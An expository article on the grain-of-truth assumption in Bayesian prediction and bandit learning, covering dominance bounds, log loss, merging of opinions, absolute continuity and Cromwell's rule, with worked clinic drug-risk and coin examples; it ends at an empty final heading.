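# The grain-of-truth assumption in Bayesian and bandit learning about unknown risk

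## What is the grain-of-truth assumption?

The grain-of-truth assumption is that a learner's initial beliefs give the truth some positive probability. The learner might be a clinic judging the risk of a new drug that has so far killed nobody, or a program about to act in a setting its makers never tested. Its initial beliefs can be far off about how large the danger is or where it lies, as long as they don't give the truth zero probability. Game theorists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the assumption mostly as a premise in theorems about when learning succeeds.

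Starting beliefs matter most when the data provide little information. Suppose the clinic has given the drug to 500 patients and none has had a fatal reaction. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem because the event could happen but its count so far is zero. A common rule of thumb, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials to get a 95% upper bound on the probability, here 0.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against relying on such bounds. A bound chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in a further prediction or decision, and starting beliefs meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations. The article recommends putting all the available information into the starting beliefs, but this leaves open what those beliefs must contain for the learner to end up right.

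### Hypotheses, weights and arms

A Bayesian learner starts from a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic account of how the observations might arise. For the clinic, three hypotheses are enough: the drug never kills, it kills one patient in 1,000, or it kills one in 100. The prior is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, say 90%, 9% and 1%. The probability given to a single hypothesis is its prior weight, w. The learner makes a forecast by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses according to their weights. This average is the Bayesian mixture, written ξ. Under ξ, the chance that the first patient has a fatal reaction is 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 19 in 100,000.

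After each patient, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability it gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The new weights are the posterior. After 500 patients without a death, the weight of "one in 100" falls from 1% to about 0.007%. The weight of "one in 1,000" falls only from 9% to about 5.7%, because 500 survivals in a row are not very surprising at that rate.

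If the true rate is one in 1,000, the mixture's forecast for the next patient, about 6 in 100,000, is too low by a factor of 17. A grain of truth therefore does not make a learner accurate at every moment, but it lets the learner recover. If the next patient dies, the probability of "never" drops to zero and that of "one in 1,000" jumps to about 99%. After the same death, a clinic that had listed only "never" and "one in 100" would be certain of a rate ten times too high.

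The clinic also has to choose which drug to prescribe, which makes its problem a bandit problem. *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives* (2018) describes a version in which a decision maker picks one of K alternatives at each stage and receives a reward from a distribution it does not know. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so the alternatives are called arms. Here the arms are the old drug and the new one. The clinic sees only what happens to a patient under the drug it prescribed, not what would have happened under the other.

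Regret is how much less reward the learner gets than the best fixed option would have given. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) defines it by comparing the learner's total loss with that of the best hypothesis in a given class. If, ignoring deaths, the new drug cures 80 patients in 100 and the old one cures 70, a clinic that gives the old drug to 200 of its patients has an expected regret of 20 cures. Some models use only simple regret, which is the shortfall of the arm the learner finally settles on and excludes losses along the way.

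### Two forms, both lower bounds

Call the process that really produces the observations the environment, μ. In its prior form, the assumption is that μ is one of the learner's hypotheses and has a prior weight w above zero. An inequality follows at once. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is w times μ. Therefore

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every sequence of observations x.

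If the true risk is one in 1,000, w is 0.09, and the clinic's mixture gives every possible record of deaths and survivals at least 9% of its true probability. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this relation dominance and stress that the constant cannot depend on x. The same 9% bound applies whether the record covers one patient or a million, so the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one cannot approach zero as the record grows.

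The risk form is about where a danger lies. It comes from *Online Learning 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, that describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's for finding rare catastrophes before a system goes into use. An arm in that model is a policy that maps inputs to behaviour. Inputs arrive according to the deployment distribution, p. The risk distribution, q, is the distribution of inputs given that the arm causes a catastrophe. The learner knows p but not q, and has only a guess at q, written q̂. The guess contains a grain of truth if

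q̂(x) ≥ q(x) / a for every input x,

where a is a constant that the learner knows. In the clinic the inputs are patients, the arm is the policy of prescribing the new drug to everyone, and the catastrophe is a death. The figures below are invented, and they give the same overall rate of one death in 1,000.

| Patients | Share of all patients (p) | Chance of death | Share of all deaths (q) | Guess (q̂) | q / q̂ |
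|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a rare gene variant | 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| With kidney disease | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| All others | 89.9% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

This guess is inaccurate. It assigns half the deaths to patients who are perfectly safe and only a tenth to the group where nine tenths of them occur. It still contains a grain of truth, with a = 9. If it had assigned zero to patients with the gene variant, no constant a would have worked, however accurate the rest of the guess was.

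It is usually easy to find some constant a that satisfies the inequality. The clinic could use p itself as its guess, and the inequality would hold with a equal to 900. In general, because no input's risk can exceed 1, one divided by the overall probability of catastrophe is always large enough. But that number is huge when catastrophe is rare, and a learner that samples from p will hardly ever see the dangerous inputs. The risk form is a substantive assumption because it requires a to be both small and known.

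Both forms are lower bounds with a constant factor, and the risk form uses 1/a where the other uses w. Neither sets an upper limit, so the learner may overrate any hypothesis or input as long as enough probability is left for the truth. The risk form can also follow from the other. If the clinic averages several candidate maps of the danger by prior weight, and the correct map has weight w, then the average satisfies the risk form with a = 1/w.

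A Bayesian learner doesn't need to know which of its weights is the *w* in the inequality to compute its mixture. In *Online Learning 2*, the learner uses *a* in its calculations, so setting *a* too low has consequences. The condition must also hold separately for every arm. The post concedes that a guess with a grain of truth for all arms on all inputs "may be very difficult" to find.

### Positive weight, realizability and absolute continuity

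A learning problem is realizable if the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and misspecified if it is not. Much of learning theory defines realizability without a prior. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024), for example, calls a problem realizable when some hypothesis labels every input correctly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term in a Bayesian sense, meaning that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability, in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The two usages agree when the learner has countably many hypotheses and gives each a positive weight, as Meulemans and colleagues assume.

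When the hypotheses form a continuum, a problem can be realizable in the sense of membership while the prior form of the assumption fails. Suppose the clinic spreads its prior evenly over all death rates from 0 to 1. The true rate is certainly among the hypotheses, but any single rate has prior probability zero, just as a single point on a line has no length, so there is no positive w to put into the inequality.

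Absolute continuity is the condition that every event to which the learner gives probability zero also has true probability zero. It is weaker than dominance because it allows the learner's probability for an event to be an arbitrarily small fraction of the true one. Suppose that a machine will fail for the first time on day n with probability 1/2ⁿ, while the learner believes the probability is 3/4ⁿ. The learner's figure for day 10 is about 1/340 of the true one, and the fraction shrinks toward zero for later days. Dominance fails because it requires a positive lower bound on that fraction. Absolute continuity still holds because the learner gives every possible day a positive probability. A grain of truth always implies absolute continuity, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out, but this example shows that absolute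 continuity does not imply a grain of truth.

Absolute continuity can fail because of events that involve infinitely many observations. Suppose the true death rate in the clinic example is one in 2,000, which is not among the clinic's three hypotheses. The mixture still gives positive probability to every finite record of deaths and survivals. But it gives zero probability to the event that the observed death rate converges to one in 2,000 over an endless run of patients, because under each of the three hypotheses the rate converges to a different value with probability one. The true probability of that event is one, so absolute continuity fails.

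### Cromwell's rule

The grain-of-truth assumption resembles an older piece of statistical advice called Cromwell's rule. As Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states it, the rule is never to give an event probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true, or probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell urged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was wrong. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, suggested that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable. A good reason to agree is that a Bayesian learner multiplies old weights by new evidence, so a weight of zero stays zero. If the clinic gives "one in 1,000" a weight of zero, no number of deaths will raise it.

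But the rule applies only to hypotheses that somebody has written down. The clinic with three positive weights obeys it, yet has no grain of truth if the real rate is one in 2,000, or if the drug is harmless for five years and then begins to kill. Nobody at the clinic thought of these possibilities. Lindley described an ideal scientist whose world includes everything, known and unknown, and who would therefore never have to rethink it, but he added that this is rarely practicable.

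Reserving some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis, is no substitute for a grain of truth. A catch-all does not assign a probability to any observation, so the learner has no forecast to average into its mixture and no product w · μ to rely on. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, represent the catch-all by sets of probability assignments. When somebody proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller remainder. This lets the learner add the theory later, but not forecast with it before anyone has thought of it. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* also argues that it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence against a theory that nobody has articulated.

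### Origin in game theory

The phrase goes back to work on repeated games. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who hold private beliefs about one another's strategies. They showed that if those beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, Bayesian updating leads in the long run to accurate prediction of play. The phrase appears in the abstract of their discussion paper of the same title, where two players' beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player assigns positive probability to the strategy the other chose.

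Demski and Garrabrant treat a grain of truth as the same property as realizability in the Bayesian sense, but call the former "technically demanding" and the latter "a technical convenience" because the two terms usually appear in different settings. The clinic's drug kills at the same rate whatever the clinic believes, so a theorist can always suppose, without contradiction, that the true rate is on the clinic's list. The supposition may be unrealistic, but it makes proofs easier.

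In a game, each player is learning about another learner, whose behaviour depends on its own beliefs about the first. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a paradox of the same kind as "this sentence is not true" arises if both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance. Adding more hypotheses to the players' lists does not obviously help. Meulemans and colleagues consider a player whose best policy is missing from the opponent's list. Adding it changes the opponent's mixture, and with it the opponent's own best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy can change the first player's best policy in turn. Avoiding this regress requires lists that already contain the policies that are optimal for players who hold those lists.

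## What does positive prior probability guarantee when a learner only predicts?

A learner that only predicts watches a sequence of observations and, before each one, gives a probability for every possible outcome. Its forecasts don't affect what happens next. An example is a statistician who reads the clinic's records as they come in but has no say in what the doctors prescribe. For such a learner, a grain of truth puts a fixed limit on the total error of its forecasts and makes them approach the true probabilities in the long run. But neither result gives a time by which the forecasts will be accurate, which matters a lot when the danger is rare.

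### Log loss and the ln(1/w) bound

Log loss scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. If an event happens, the loss is 0.01 nats for a forecast of 0.99, 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5, and 4.6 for a forecast of 0.01. If the learner gave the outcome a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

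Somebody who knew μ would suffer log loss too, because nobody can foresee the outcome of a random event. So the learner's excess loss is what matters, meaning its own loss minus the loss of a forecaster who knows μ. When outcome xₜ occurs, the excess is

ln μ(xₜ | past) − ln ξ(xₜ | past).

The probability of a whole record is the product of the step-by-step forecasts, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over the steps. The bound then takes four lines, with x standing for a record of any length:

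1. ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x), because the prior contains a grain of truth.
2. μ(x) / ξ(x) ≤ 1/w, after dividing both sides by w · ξ(x).
3. ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w), after taking logarithms.
4. The left side is the excess loss summed over every step, so the total excess never exceeds ln(1/w).

The bound does not depend on the length of the record. If w = 0.01, the learner's total log loss exceeds the informed forecaster's by at most 4.6 nats, which is the loss from giving a probability of 1% to a single event that is certain to happen. The bound grows slowly as the prior weight shrinks, reaching 13.8 nats at a weight of one in a million.

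The excess can be negative at a single step, because a wrong forecast sometimes gives the observed outcome a higher probability than the true forecast does. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, works with its expected value given the past, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true forecast and the learner's and is never negative. The sum of these divergences over all steps, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce, is again at most ln(1/w). An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the learner's next-step forecasts converge to the true ones with probability one. The bound also limits how often the learner's forecasts can be far from the true ones. With two possible outcomes and w = 0.01, the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more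 than 0.05 is at most about 920, however long the sequence is.

Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, gives a simpler case that shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose each hypothesis predicts a single sequence, and the learner always predicts the outcome with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates hypotheses that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so the remaining weight never falls below its prior weight w, and the learner can make at most log₂(1/w) wrong predictions, which means no more than six when w = 0.01.

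### The coin example

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The learner gives this true hypothesis a weight of 0.01 and gives the other 0.99 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The learner's first forecast for heads is 0.501.

A head multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On a log scale, a head adds 0.182 nats of evidence and a tail subtracts 0.223. Heads come up 60% of the time, so a toss adds 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020 nats, on average. The odds start at 99 to 1 against the truth, and ln 99 is about 4.6. At that average rate, the odds reach even after about 230 tosses.

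| Tosses | Average log odds for the truth (nats) | Standard deviation | Forecast for heads at the average | Excess loss so far at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 0 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 100 | −2.6 | 2.0 | 0.507 | 1.9 |
| 230 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 0.600 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 0.600 | 4.6 |

The figure of 230 is rough because individual runs vary. After that many tosses, a run one standard deviation from the average leaves odds of about 20 to 1 for or against the truth. After 1,000 tosses, even a run two standard deviations below the average favours the truth by about 20 to 1.

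The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which makes the total excess loss equal to the logarithm of the truth's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. The posterior weight cannot exceed 1, which again shows that the total cannot exceed ln(1/w). In this example the total eventually reaches the full 4.6 nats, most of it before the odds reach even. The same bound applies from any point in the data onward. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) uses the fact that the expected error still to come is at most the logarithm of 1 over the truth's current posterior weight, which is 0.69 nats at even odds.

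An unlucky run can make the learner's forecasts much worse for a while. Lattimore and colleagues use a fair coin and a learner that also considers the hypothesis "always heads". Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weights, so ln(1/w) is 0.69. If the coin lands heads ten times in a row (a 1 in 1,024 chance), the learner gives tails a probability of about 1 in 2,050 on the next toss. If that toss lands tails, the learner's loss on it is 6.9 nats greater than the informed forecaster's. The bound still holds, because the learner's total loss over the ten heads was 6.2 nats lower than the forecaster's. But the learner's forecast just before the tail was very poor, and its good score on earlier tosses doesn't help anyone who has to rely on that forecast.

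This is why the limit on the sum of KL divergences holds only on average. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum stays below

e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

With w = 0.01 and a 0.1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 289 nats. That is far above the average of 4.6, but far below the 4,605 that Markov's inequality gives from the average alone. The fair-coin example shows that there is little room to improve the formula.

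### When the posterior settles on the truth

Posterior consistency means that the truth's posterior weight tends to 1, with probability one, as data accumulate. The coin learner has it because each toss gives, on average, positive evidence for the truth, so by the law of large numbers the log odds in favor of the truth grow without limit. Hutter describes the general version for hypotheses under which the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The average evidence against a rival is then its KL divergence from the truth, which is zero only if the two are identical.

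For an arbitrary countable set of hypotheses, positive prior weight on the truth is enough only if an infinite run of data would distinguish the truth from every rival. This means that for each rival, some event defined on the infinite record has probability one under the truth and zero under the rival. In the coin example, one such event is that the share of heads converges to 0.6.

The proof uses, for each rival, an event that has probability one under the true process and probability zero under that rival. There are countably many rivals, so with true probability one these events all occur together. Their joint occurrence has probability zero under every rival, and so also under the weighted average of the rivals. As the record grows, the probability of the data under that average, divided by their probability under the true process, therefore tends to zero, and so does the rivals' combined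 posterior weight. The proof needs countably many rivals because uncountably many events that each have probability one need not all occur together.

The extra condition can easily fail. Suppose the statistician considers two hypotheses that give the clinic's first patient different risks but agree about every later patient. After the first result, no later result can shift the odds between them, so the posterior never settles on either. The statistician can still predict well, because the two hypotheses now give identical forecasts. Removing duplicates from the list beforehand would be hard, because whether two hypotheses agree can depend on the data. Hutter gives an example in which two hypotheses agree forever if the first observation is 1 and differ forever if it is 0.

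### Forecasts for the whole future

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem on this point in 1962. In the terms used here, suppose that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, so that the learner gives probability zero only to events that have true probability zero. Then, with true probability one,

the largest value of |ξ(A | past) − μ(A | past)|, over all events A, tends to zero as the past grows.

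This property is called merging. The event A can be that the next patient dies, that at least three of the next thousand die, or that nobody ever dies of the drug again. Merging requires the learner's probabilities for all such events to come within the same small margin of the true ones at the same time. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates how strong this requirement is with the puzzle of whether all ravens are black. If they are, and the learner's prior contains a grain of truth, its probability that no non-black raven will ever turn up tends to 1, even though it has seen only finitely many birds at any point.

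A grain of truth implies absolute continuity, so it also implies merging. Hutter stresses that the result needs little else when the truth belongs to a countable set of hypotheses with positive weights. The observations may depend on one another, and the process may change over time or do something irreversible. At this level of generality, the theorem gives no rate of convergence. In Hutter's account, forecasting a block of h observations multiplies the error bound by h, and there is no explicit bound for forecasts of the infinite future.

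The proof uses the likelihood ratio Z = ξ(x)/μ(x), where x is the record so far. If outcome a comes next, Z is multiplied by ξ(a | past)/μ(a | past). When we average this factor using the true probabilities μ(a | past), the μ's cancel, leaving the sum of the learner's own probabilities, which is 1. (If some outcomes are truly impossible, the average can be lower but not higher.) So Z, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, is not expected to grow.

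In a fair game, a fortune that can never become negative cannot keep swinging between two fixed levels, because someone could then profit on average by buying at the lower level and selling at the higher one. So Z settles to a limit with probability one. A grain of truth keeps this limit at w or above, and absolute continuity alone still makes it positive with probability one. In the coin example, Z starts at 1 and ends at 0.01.

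Once Z has settled at a positive level, further data hardly change it. The learner must then assign nearly the true probability to whatever long continuation occurs, so its probability for any future event is also close to the true one.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem in a different way that makes it look less impressive. If two forecasters keep disagreeing by more than some fixed amount, they can keep making bets that both expect to win. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of coming out ahead in the long run and thinks it impossible that the other will. Absolute continuity rules out this kind of disagreement about what is possible. They conclude that assuming absolute continuity already assumes most of the agreement that the theorem appears to produce.

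This objection leaves the theorem intact but shows that absolute continuity is more than a mild technical condition. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that a learner who gives every finite record a positive probability can merge with the truth only if absolute continuity holds. The paper adds that the theorem needs countably additive probabilities, meaning that the probability of a countable list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theories of subjective probability drop this requirement, and merging can then fail. Countable additivity is usually not a problem for a learner with an explicit list of hypotheses, and the main doubt is whether the list includes the truth.

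### Late mistakes and unseen outcomes

In the clinic's example, a small total error can hide a large error on one patient. The statistician starts from the clinic's prior, which gave 9% to the true rate of one in 1,000, so the total excess loss over an informed forecaster is at most ln(1/0.09), or 2.41 nats. If the first 500 patients survive, the statistician's loss is 0.45 nats lower than the informed forecaster's, because the statistician expected fewer deaths. If patient 501 then dies, the statistician's loss on that death is 2.85 nats higher than the informed forecaster's. That one death brings the total excess loss to 2.40 nats, nearly the limit for all patients.

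The bound doesn't restrict when the loss occurs. Suppose a learner gives 99% to "this machine never fails" and 1% to the truth, which is that it runs perfectly until day n and then fails. The two hypotheses make the same forecasts for every day before n, so no evidence separates them until then. On day n the learner gives failure a probability of 1% and incurs a loss of 4.6 nats. Hutter makes the same point with a sequence of ones that turns to zeros after n steps, for arbitrarily large n. Merging doesn't help before day n either, since the learner remains 99% sure until then that the machine will never fail.

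A narrower set of hypotheses gives more information about when errors occur. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that for independent draws from a fixed distribution, the typical error after n observations shrinks like 1/√n. No comparable useful statement exists for Solomonoff's prior, which gives positive weight to every computable process and more weight to those with short programs. Leike calls its convergence both fast and slow. On a computable sequence, the learner's total number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence, but its confidence in the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

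The learner also can't compute its current error, because its KL divergence from the truth depends on the unknown μ. Lattimore and colleagues bound this error by the information the learner expects to gain from the next observation, divided by w · δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every step. The learner can compute it if it knows w, as it does when it spreads its prior weight evenly over a finite list that contains the truth. Even then the safety margin is large, since with w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the learner must multiply its expected information gain by 2,000.

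Nats are also a poor measure of harm. Hutter extends the results to other kinds of loss, such as the harm from a wrong decision, provided the loss has an upper limit. The guarantee scales with that limit, so if a catastrophe is a million times worse than an ordinary error, the permitted excess loss is a million times larger too. Counting wrong predictions is even less informative. Both the statistician and the informed forecaster would predict "survives" for every patient, so the statistician would have no excess errors, however badly it underrated the risk of death.

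*Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that the difference between the learner's probability and the true one goes to zero for every possible next outcome, including outcomes that don't occur. No such result holds for their ratio, because the true probability of a rare outcome may itself approach zero. Suppose the drug's risk falls so quickly as doctors gain experience that there may never be another death. The learner could then put the risk at a tenth of its true value forever. The difference between the two figures would become tiny, but the expected loss from deaths, calculated with the learner's figure, would still be a tenth of the correct value.

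This convergence concerns only the data the learner receives. If the clinic prescribes only the old drug, the statistician's forecasts about those patients will become accurate, but the statistician may remain completely wrong about the new drug without ever making a bad forecast. Leike concludes the same for a learner that chooses its own actions. Through merging, it learns the value of the policy it follows, but it may learn nothing about the policies it never tries.

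## Must the true environment itself have positive prior probability?

The true environment does not need positive prior probability if the learner only has to forecast the next few observations. It is enough for the prior to give some weight to hypotheses close to the truth, even if the truth itself is not among the learner's hypotheses. Accurate forecasts for the whole infinite future require absolute continuity, which is still weaker than a grain of truth.

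### A uniform prior over a coin's bias

Suppose a learner has a uniform prior from 0 to 1 over a coin's probability of heads, and the true value is 0.6. Any single value has prior probability zero, so the prior contains no grain of truth. After k heads in n tosses, averaging over all the possible values gives a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the probability of heads on the next toss. Laplace proposed this rule for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, as Ryabko recounts in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020). With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast is 61/102, or 0.598. By the law of large numbers, the forecast converges to 0.6 with probability one.

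The learner's excess log loss can be worked out exactly. Before any tosses, the learner considers every number of heads from 0 to n equally likely, and every order of a given number of heads equally likely too. So it gives a particular record with k heads the probability 1/(n + 1), divided by the number of possible orders. The true coin gives that record the probability P(k), its chance of k heads in n tosses, divided by the same number of orders. The excess loss is therefore

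ln(n + 1) + ln P(k).

Since P(k) is at most 1, the excess never exceeds ln(n + 1) on any record. It is usually about half that, ½ ln n plus a constant, because the number of heads varies over a range of roughly √n values, so P(k) shrinks like 1/√n. With a bias of 0.6, the expected excess is 1.6 nats after 100 tosses, 3.9 after 10,000 and 6.2 after a million.

The earlier learner that gave the true bias a weight of 0.01 has an expected total excess loss of at most 4.6 nats. The uniform learner's expected excess loss passes that figure after about 41,000 tosses and grows without limit, but its average per toss still goes to zero. Other priors can't do much better for all coins at once. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, puts the best achievable loss at half the logarithm of n plus 1.

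A uniform prior over death rates would serve the clinic badly at first, because it gives the first patient a 50% chance of dying. After 500 survivals, its forecast is 1 in 502, about twice the true rate of one in 1,000. The forecast from the clinic's three-hypothesis mixture, which did contain a grain of truth, was too low by a factor of 17 at that point. But the uniform learner's total log loss is by then 5.7 nats higher than the informed forecaster's, mostly because it overestimated the risk to the early patients.

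### Why merging fails and weak merging holds

The true probability that the share of heads converges to exactly 0.6 is 1. The uniform learner gives this event probability zero at the start and after any finite number of tosses, because its posterior is always spread over a continuum of biases. Merging requires the largest gap between the learner's probabilities and the true probabilities of future events to shrink to zero, but here it stays at 1.

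The learner's forecasts are also wrong for finite stretches of tosses if they are long enough. Suppose it has seen n tosses, 60% of them heads, and has to forecast the share of heads in the next 100n. With the true coin, that share has a 95% chance of falling within a narrow band around 0.6 (0.590 to 0.610 when n is 100). The learner gives that band a probability of only about 15%, because it is still unsure of the bias. More data will correct the forecast for a stretch of this length, but the learner will always be just as wrong about some longer stretch.

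Forecasts for any fixed number of upcoming tosses do become accurate, which is called weak merging. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, studied several senses of merging because the concept is used in the theory of infinite games and dynamic economies.

No other prior would make the learner merge with every coin. For each bias, the learner would have to give positive probability to the event that the share of heads converges to that bias. These events exclude one another, so at most countably many can have positive probability, but there are uncountably many biases. Ryabko therefore considers merging far too strong a standard for most applications.

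If the learner gives positive probability to every finite record that can occur, merging requires absolute continuity. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, credit this result to Kalai and Lehrer (1994) and extend it to cases where absolute continuity holds only in part. Any true process can be split into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's beliefs and a part that those beliefs rule out. If the first part has weight δ, the learner merges with the truth with probability δ. With probability 1 − δ, the largest difference between the learner's probabilities and the true ones tends to 1.

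For example, suppose a mint makes a coin with bias 0.6 with probability 70% and a coin with bias 0.55 otherwise, and the learner considers only biases of 0.5 and 0.6. The learner merges with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in maximal disagreement. For the uniform learner, δ is zero, so it always ends in maximal disagreement, even though it forecasts the next toss very well.

Absolute continuity is also a poor guide to how close two opinions are. Nielsen and Stewart point out that it fails if the learner assigns probability zero to an event whose true probability is one in a million, but can hold if the learner assigns 0.01 to an event whose true probability is 0.99.

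### A bound relative to any hypothesis

The derivation of the ln(1/w) bound never uses the fact that μ is true. Let ν be any hypothesis in the prior, with weight w. The mixture is at least w times ν on every record x, so

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w).

The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of ν by at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on ν. This bound holds on every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the learner's prior, so it doesn't depend on the process that generates the data.

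A learner can therefore predict well using a hypothesis that is close to the truth but not exactly true. Suppose the coin's bias is 0.6, and the learner assigns prior probability 0.99 to a fair coin and 0.01 to a bias of 0.59. The second hypothesis has an expected log loss about 0.0002 nats per toss higher than the truth, so the learner's expected excess loss after n tosses is at most 4.6 + 0.0002n nats. Over 1,000 tosses, the error in the hypothesis adds only 0.2 nats. Over a million, it adds about 207, and the learner's forecast settles at 0.59.

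The remaining error disappears if the list contains better and better approximations. Suppose the learner gives positive weight to every bias that is a rational number, and the true bias is 1/√2, which is irrational. The list omits the true bias but contains 0.7, 0.71, 0.707 and so on, so the learner's average excess loss goes to zero. Ryabko gives this example and a much broader one. A process has finite memory if its next outcome depends only on a fixed number of recent outcomes. A suitable mixture of predictors for such processes also predicts every stationary process (one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time), however long its memory.

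Log loss only lightly penalizes understating a rare danger. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, the hypothesis that it kills one in 10,000 adds only 0.0014 nats of expected log loss per patient, about the same as mistaking a coin's bias of 0.6 for 0.574. A hypothesis can therefore give a reassuring bound and still understate the risk tenfold.

### Positive weight near the truth

Under a uniform prior no single bias has a weight to put into the bound, but every interval of biases does. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Let A be the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence (also called relative entropy) from the truth is at most ε per observation, and let W be the prior weight of the whole set. The learner's expected excess loss after n observations is then at most

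ln(1/W) + εn.

The first term is the loss from having to find the set A, and the second is the loss from using hypotheses in A that aren't quite true. When we divide by n, the first term goes to zero as the data accumulate. If every such neighbourhood of the truth has positive weight, ε can be as small as we like, so the average excess loss also goes to zero.

The half logarithm follows from the same formula. With ε = 1/n, the neighbourhood of a bias of 0.6 is an interval about 1.4/√n wide, and under a uniform prior its weight equals its width. The bound becomes 1 + ln(√n/1.4), which again grows like ½ ln n.

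In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem about priors that put positive weight on every relative-entropy neighbourhood of the truth. If the data are independent draws, the posterior concentrates on any set of hypotheses around the truth that some sequence of statistical tests can reliably separate from the rest. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, such tests always exist for the sets that matter to prediction, so the learner's next-step forecasts converge to the true ones. A prior spread evenly over coin biases from 0 to 0.5 violates the condition if the true bias is 0.6. The closest hypothesis, a fair coin, has a divergence of 0.020 nats from the true coin, and the learner keeps losing about that much per toss.

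When observations depend on the past, a slowly growing total loss guarantees only that bad forecasts become rare, not that every late forecast is good. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky call this weaker kind of success almost weak merging. It requires the learner's forecasts for the near future to approach the true ones, except at a set of times whose share of all times shrinks to zero. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for almost weak merging and shows that such merging occurs in many cases without absolute continuity. One sufficient condition is that the learner's beliefs are "diffused" around the truth, which roughly means that they give some weight to every small neighbourhood of it.

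For the uniform coin learner, the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) falls toward zero, though only like 1/√n, whereas under absolute continuity it would settle at a positive level. The average excess loss vanishes if the expected logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) grows more slowly than n, so the ratio may fall quite fast as long as it does not fall exponentially.

The exceptions that almost weak merging allows could be important. Suppose a machine is under unusual strain on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These days make up a vanishing share of all days, so a learner could misjudge the risk on every one of them and still satisfy almost weak merging.

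### Inconsistent priors

Putting prior weight near the truth does not guarantee that a learner finds it if nearness is measured in a looser sense than relative entropy. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed this in 1986 with the problem of measuring a fixed quantity when the distribution of the measurement errors is unknown. Their learner uses a standard prior over error distributions that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth in the usual sense of closeness between distributions. For some true error distributions, its posterior still concentrates around wrong values of the quantity as measurements accumulate.

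This does not contradict Schwartz's theorem, because the standard prior fails the theorem's relative-entropy condition. The prior puts all its weight on error distributions concentrated on countably many values, while the true errors can take any value on a continuum. Each of the learner's hypotheses therefore gives probability zero to something that is certain to happen, which makes its relative entropy from the truth infinite. The problem doesn't arise for observations with finitely many possible outcomes, such as coin tosses and dice rolls, because the two kinds of neighbourhood then agree near the truth. When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the learner has to check the condition, because a prior that looks broad may fail it.

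### Do most priors fail?

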